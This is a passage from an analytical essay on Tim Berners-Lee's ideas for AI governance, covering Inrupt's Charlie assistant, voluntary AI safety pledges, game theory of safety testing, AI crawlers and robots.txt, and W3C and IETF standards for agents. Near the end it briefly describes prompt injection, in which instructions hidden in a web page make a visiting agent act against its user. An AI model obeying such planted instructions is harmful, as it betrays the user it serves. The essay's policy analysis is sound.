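Berners-Lee now hopes to sell Charlie. He co-founded Inrupt, a company launched in 2018 that builds on Solid, and is its chief technology officer. Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) describes software that sits between a user and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Charlie selects the data in the user's store that is relevant to a question, removes anything that identifies the user, and makes the rest less precise before sending it to the model. If a woman training for a half marathon asks about running shoes, the model might receive her approximate weekly mileage and a slightly wrong age, but not her name.

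This design protects privacy by technical means, but it does not create the legal duty that the imagined Charlie claimed to have. Inrupt's business plan makes the need for such a duty clearer. The company plans to offer Charlie through banks, phone companies and retailers. Berners-Lee told The Verge that doctors and lawyers serve the interests of the client, "not of the person who pays them". A shoe retailer that pays for Charlie would presumably like it to recommend the retailer's own shoes, and Inrupt promises such businesses that value will flow back to the company the customer chose. Inrupt says that it cannot see users' data and that access requires consent, which the user can withdraw, but these safeguards do not prevent Charlie from favoring the retailer's shoes.

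Berners-Lee stands to gain if governments take some of his advice. Laws that gave people control of their data, or made services exchange it in common formats, would enlarge the market for Inrupt's data stores. He spoke to AFP on 3 June 2026, the day he and Inrupt's chief executive, John Bruce, presented Charlie at the SXSW London festival (SXSW London's *Meet Charlie*, 2026). In his favour, he described Charlie in 2017, before Inrupt launched, and Inrupt has no obvious stake in an international AI laboratory. His advice on data and assistants deserves more caution than his advice on containment, because he has his own products to sell in those areas.

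### The case for early regulation

Berners-Lee sees AI governance as urgent because he thinks the web went wrong with social media and its addictive feeds, and that governments have spent a decade trying to catch up. "The time to decide the governance model for AI was yesterday," he wrote in the Guardian in September 2025. He called regulation and global governance "technically feasible, but reliant on political willpower".

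Berners-Lee is most concrete about social media. He told PBS that governments could outlaw certain algorithms as they outlaw certain drugs. He said people can blame the author of an infuriating post, but they can also blame the algorithm if it puts that post in a million people's feeds. He agreed that such a law would restrict how companies amplify posts and leave people free to write them. He added that fraud was illegal before the web and is still illegal on it. He has not drafted an equivalent rule for AI, though a company could tune a chatbot to keep people talking much as it tunes a feed to keep them scrolling.

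He also wants interoperability between rival services. He told The Verge that Microsoft's customers can keep files in Dropbox, but that what Apple stores for its customers cannot be stored in Google's cloud. Interoperability between AI assistants could let a user who had spent two years telling one assistant about their health and family take that record to a competitor. When the interviewer asked if market forces alone could bring this about, he said, "I cannot see it happening with market forces." He mentioned the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that governments should require it.

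He also has doubts about regulators. Asked whether European rules could hold AI companies in check, he said that AI was changing too fast to tell. Regulators might start with its effect on jobs in one industry and soon be worrying about superintelligence. He also called the European law behind websites' cookie notices "a badly written law", because it should have let sites handle many cookies without a pop-up. These doubts weaken his case for speed, since a government that hurries may regulate the wrong thing. But they count more against detailed rules than against general ones. A law that specifies a pop-up can become a nuisance within a few years. A duty to serve the user's interests would still make sense if the technology changed. He has not said which regulator should enforce such a duty, what the penalties should be, or which AI systems it should cover.

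### The letter to the United Nations

In July 2024 Berners-Lee had signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024), which appears to make the opposite case. His co-signatories were Vint Cerf, one of the internet's pioneers, and more than 30 others, most of them engineers who had worked in its standards bodies. UN member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that also covered AI. The signatories credited the internet's success to W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Both are voluntary, open and run from the bottom up. The signatories argued that the internet has no centre of control because it consists of separate networks that each take part for their own reasons. They feared that some proposals for the compact would impose a hierarchy on technical matters, and objected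 that states were writing it with little input from anyone else.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a group of civil society organisations, called these fears "misplaced and alarmist" in August. It pointed out that the draft told governments to work with companies, engineers and civil society, and argued that states must act because leaving connectivity to the market had failed, with "half the world still offline". That figure was too high. A month later, Berners-Lee and Leith put the share online at nearly 70 per cent, which still left about 2.5 billion people unconnected. The forum also criticised the bottom-up model itself, calling it "aspirational rather than a description of present realities". According to Bot Populi's *the imperatives of digital governance today*, the forum blamed existing digital governance for entrenching the fiefdoms of Big Tech.

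W3C and the IETF could reply that they write technical standards and have no power to break up a monopoly. But the signatories had weakened that defence by writing that the success of the two bodies "can be measured by where the Internet is today". If the standards bodies can take credit for bringing most of the world online, it is fair to ask whether they also share responsibility for the companies that came to dominate the Internet. Four months earlier, Berners-Lee had himself come close to the forum's view. In his letter for the web's 35th birthday, reproduced in *Heal an ailing web* (2024), he complained of monopolisation and said that governance, "which should correct for this, has failed to do so".

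Berners-Lee's support for AI regulation mostly fits the open letter he signed. The letter acknowledges that technical design alone cannot deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that "Government engagement" is needed to deal with many abuses. A ban on addictive algorithms, or a rule requiring AI assistants to serve their users, would govern what companies do and leave the internet's protocols to engineers. A central AI laboratory would not contradict the letter either, because its argument is based on how the internet is built and it makes no claim about AI.

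Interoperability is a difficult case because a government that orders AI companies to exchange data must either choose a technical format or let someone else choose it. The letter implies that an open standards body should choose the format and the law should require only that companies comply. Berners-Lee has not said this explicitly about AI, though he has a particular reason to, since his Solid project would be one of the candidates.

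The letter's signatories have not all drawn the same lesson for AI. Cerf was concerned about who would sit on the UN's new AI committees, and asked if the secretary-general would go on hand-picking the members (heise online's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance*). Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet governance specialist who also signed, responded in October 2026 to a call by the leaders of more than 30 countries for mandatory testing of advanced AI and a possible new international institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) considers the testing essential but is wary of the institution. He would rather build expertise in many places and connect it, as the internet's standards bodies and address registries do, so that governments don't have to rely on AI companies for the evidence used to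 regulate those companies.

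## Does the way the web was governed suit AI?

Komaitis wants AI governance to resemble the internet's standards bodies, which cannot fine anyone. But browser makers mostly follow the W3C's standards because they fear that pages will otherwise fail in their browsers. An AI company that ignored a safety rule might face no such problem, and might even release its product sooner.

### Page formats and safety tests

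Suppose two browser makers must each choose between two page formats, A and B. If they choose the same format, every page works in both browsers and each company earns 3. If they choose differently, authors have to write each page twice, so fewer of them bother, and each company earns 1. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Illustration: choosing a format | Second company picks A | Second company picks B |
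|---|---|---|
| First company picks A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| First company picks B | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both companies have settled on A, one that switched to B alone would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1. They need somewhere to meet and agree, but nobody has to enforce the agreement.

Now suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to run an expensive safety test that delays a new model by months. If both test, each earns 3. If only one skips the test, it reaches customers first and earns 4, while its rival earns 1. If both skip, each earns 2.

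| Illustration: running a safety test | Second company tests | Second company skips |
|---|---|---|
| First company tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever its rival does, the first company earns more by skipping the test, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests and 2 instead of 1 if the rival skips. The same is true for the second company, so both skip and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies met and promised to test, each would still gain by breaking its promise. A fine of more than 1 for skipping would remove that gain.

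Real browser makers cooperated less than the first table suggests. Netscape and Microsoft, for example, both made their own additions to HTML. The table leaves out the temptation to do this because it treats the two formats as equally good for both companies. A company that owned format A might earn 4 if everyone used A and only 2 if everyone used B. It would still rather use the same format as its rival than a different one, but it would first try to get everyone to use A.

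AI companies may have more reason to cooperate than the second table shows, because a disaster could hurt all of them. Suppose that if either company skips the test, the risk of a disaster reduces each company's earnings by 2 on average. When only one skips, it now earns 2 and its rival loses 1. When both skip, both earn nothing. A company should now test if its rival tests, since 3 is better than 2, but it should still skip if its rival skips, since earning nothing is better than losing 1.

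Shared fear thus brings the AI companies closer to the browser makers' position, in which each will do its part if the other does. This is the best argument for Berners-Lee's hope that the companies might cooperate, but it has two weaknesses. First, a browser maker can see which format a rival uses by opening its browser, while an AI company cannot easily tell whether a rival tested a model properly, so the companies would need inspectors. Second, the fear must be strong enough. If a company puts its own expected loss below 1, because it thinks a disaster unlikely or expects other people to bear most of the damage, it gains by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does.

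### How Do Not Track failed

W3C has tried to standardise Do Not Track, which would cost companies money. This browser setting sent websites and advertisers a request not to follow the user around the web. In 2011, W3C formed a working group to define the signal and agree on how companies should respond. Publishers and advertising networks could honour or ignore the request, according to an article carried by Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group.

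The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, proposed exempting targeted advertising from the Do Not Track standard and letting people opt out through its own scheme. The working group rejected this (Out-Law News' *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard*). Advertisers also disliked browsers that turned the setting on by default, and the alliance said companies would not obey a signal that the user had not chosen to send (Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*).

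By 2013 every major browser offered the setting, but that year the alliance left what it called "a forum that has failed" (MediaPost's *Digital Ad Alliance No Longer Aligned, Pulls Out Of Web Privacy Initiative*). The group then split in a vote on whether to continue. The Register (2013) reported that advertisers' representatives had no confidence in the work, while browser makers and privacy advocates wanted to go on. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded". Jia (2019) sent the notice in Berners-Lee's name as Director.

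The group wrote a specification and browsers sent the signal, so the failure was not in the engineering. An advertiser that honoured the signal would have lost revenue to competitors that did not, much as an AI company that runs a safety test loses customers to one that skips it. W3C's defenders can fairly reply that lawmakers could have required companies to obey the signal, and the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called a working system "long overdue". W3C's specification would then have been useful, because the law could have referred to it.

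### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

A website's robots.txt file is also only a request to crawlers, and many more site owners now make such requests. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in the training collections studied. The paper describes the file as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

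Estimates of how often AI companies ignore robots.txt vary widely. The highest come from TollBit, a firm that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26 per cent of requests from AI bots bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the figure was 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites had reached forbidden pages (Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*). This last figure covers one region and counts fetchers instead of requests, so it does not show an improvement.

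TollBit has an interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work, and academic studies report milder findings. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one that found moderate compliance, with some violations coming from bots posing as other bots, and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. But a study cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often than lenient ones.

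Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a crawler. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT opens a web page to answer a user's question, because a person asked for the page. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same view and that, according to Google's documentation, such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

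Berners-Lee's imagined assistant, Charlie, would face the same question. If Bob asks Charlie to read an article, Charlie is acting like a browser, and browsers do not check robots.txt. But the publisher may lose the visit that would have funded the article. A duty to put Bob first seems to favour opening the page, and robots.txt gives no guidance because its designers were thinking of crawlers that copy pages in bulk. The courts have not settled the question either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* recounts that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent to the retailer.

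### The voluntary pledges of late 2026

AI companies have made promises that resemble the Contract for the Web. On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An early news report gave the totals as six countries and ten companies.

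Some of the text is more specific than most of the Contract. Developers promise to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would let outsiders compare companies, as the Contract's portal would have done had it opened.

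The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could therefore refuse a test by saying it had judged the test inappropriate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so a signatory that delayed a model for testing could lose customers to Google or Meta.

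Google DeepMind and the chip maker Nvidia helped draw up the Dumfries House Principles, but this text is less demanding. The Ditchley Foundation, which held the 2022 meeting described in Berners-Lee's memoir, published the ten principles on 4 December after a summit convened by King Charles III. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to stay in control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The Contract had a list of endorsers, but Ditchley's announcement names only organisations whose staff contributed and lists no signatories, so it is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the principles.

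Supporters can argue that such texts lead to law, as Adrian Lovett of the Web Foundation argued for the Contract. Their case is stronger than his was, because Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Web Foundation had no comparable way to get governments to negotiate.

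### What an AI laboratory could give away

CERN took little risk when it released the web's code. People later used the web to spread false medical claims, but someone who downloaded the server software gained only the ability to publish pages. Someone who downloads the files that make up a powerful AI model can run it and may be able to remove its safeguards. The Paris Call acknowledges this danger but defends the benefits of models whose developers publish those files.

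Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, assessed the idea of a CERN for AI soon after the European Union finalised its AI Act in 2024. It considered a body that would coordinate safety research, a more modest project than Berners-Lee's proposed laboratory for building and containing a superintelligence. Even this body would need its own data centres, secure long-term funding, and privileged access to companies' best models and their training data.

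Access may be the hardest of these to get. Leading companies had already promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubted that the promises would achieve much without regulation. Thorough testing may also require researchers to copy a model, and the copy could spread before they finished testing it. Research into how models work internally would be easier to arrange, since it may not need the latest models.

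The supporters Chatham House cites want somewhat different things. The computer scientist Gary Marcus emphasises scientific openness. Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, was drawn to a controlled, centralised setting without a profit motive. Holger Hoos, a professor, hopes the laboratory would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Chatham House is less sure that the laboratory could attract it, because researchers may not want to work somewhere that lacks the most capable systems. It also worries that moving safety researchers out of the companies would leave fewer of them close enough to notice problems.

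A laboratory could still publish a good deal without releasing a dangerous model. Chatham House says private companies may produce too few benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. Sharing these would preserve much of what was useful in CERN's example, although developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the results meaningless.

CERN's system of control would be harder to copy. Each member state has one vote on its council, which makes it difficult for any one of them, or for a company, to take over. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and neither government is likely to accept an equal vote with every other member over a technology in which it leads. Chatham House concluded that a CERN for AI could make valuable contributions to safety research but could not replace regulation. It suggested that other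 models might work better, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Neither of the two AI companies in the example could tell whether the other had run the test, and an inspectorate would come closer to solving that problem.

### Does AI really have no W3C?

In November 2025, Berners-Lee told The Verge that AI had no W3C. This was fair at the time. W3C already had an interest group on the web and AI, but the group can only write reports, and its charter rules out work on Recommendations (W3C (2025)). His remark is less fair now, because in October 2026 Le Hegaret (2026) argued in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* that W3C should become the place where AI companies and the rest of the web discuss the risks of AI agents and write standards for them.

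Le Hegaret, who leads W3C's technical strategy, says that every major AI platform now includes a browser that an agent can operate. Daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700 per cent in the year to September, according to Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing such traffic. But another security firm found that only 2.3 per cent of the agent visits it recorded in June were to checkout and payment pages. If agents are not yet doing much of people's shopping, W3C still has time to agree on rules before many businesses come to depend on there being none.

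The paper proposes an Agentic Web Working Group to cover security, privacy and the identification of agents. KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026) describes some of the paper's principles. A person should give real consent before an agent does anything with serious consequences, and should be able to see what it did and withdraw its authority. Payments should have spending limits and clear receipts. The paper also warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make a visiting agent act against its user. None of this is binding, but de Vries (2026), who sits on W3C's Advisory Board, reports in *Reflections from TPAC 2026* that there was "broad consensus" at W3C's annual meeting to form the group.

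*User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a W3C note, comes very close to Berners-Lee's idea of a loyal assistant. It states that software acting for someone on the web owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty, and must put the user first when interests conflict. Notably, its co-editor Yasskin works for Google, which sells advertising. But W3C and its members have not endorsed the note, and it contains no penalty for a company whose assistant favours a paying retailer.

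Two IETF groups are working on the crawler problem. One is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may use their content for training. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, stresses that the group does not try to enforce those wishes. The other group, Web Bot Auth, is developing cryptographic proof of a bot's identity, which could supply part of what Berners-Lee's pay-per-page idea lacked. Crawlers could prove their identity and then pay, though a dishonest operator could still disguise its crawler as a human reader.

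The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were among its founders, and Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. These rivals had the same reason to share a protocol as browser makers had to share a page format, since a tool built for one company's model then works with the others.

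All these projects concern how agents connect to websites, tools and one another. A W3C standard could specify how an agent asks permission before spending $500 of its user's money. It would not determine whether a company may train a more powerful model, what tests the model must pass, or who can order the company to switch it off. National governments and the European Union, whose AI Act is a product safety law, make the binding rules on those questions. The Paris Call leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", and where those authorities have set none, the companies decide for themselves.
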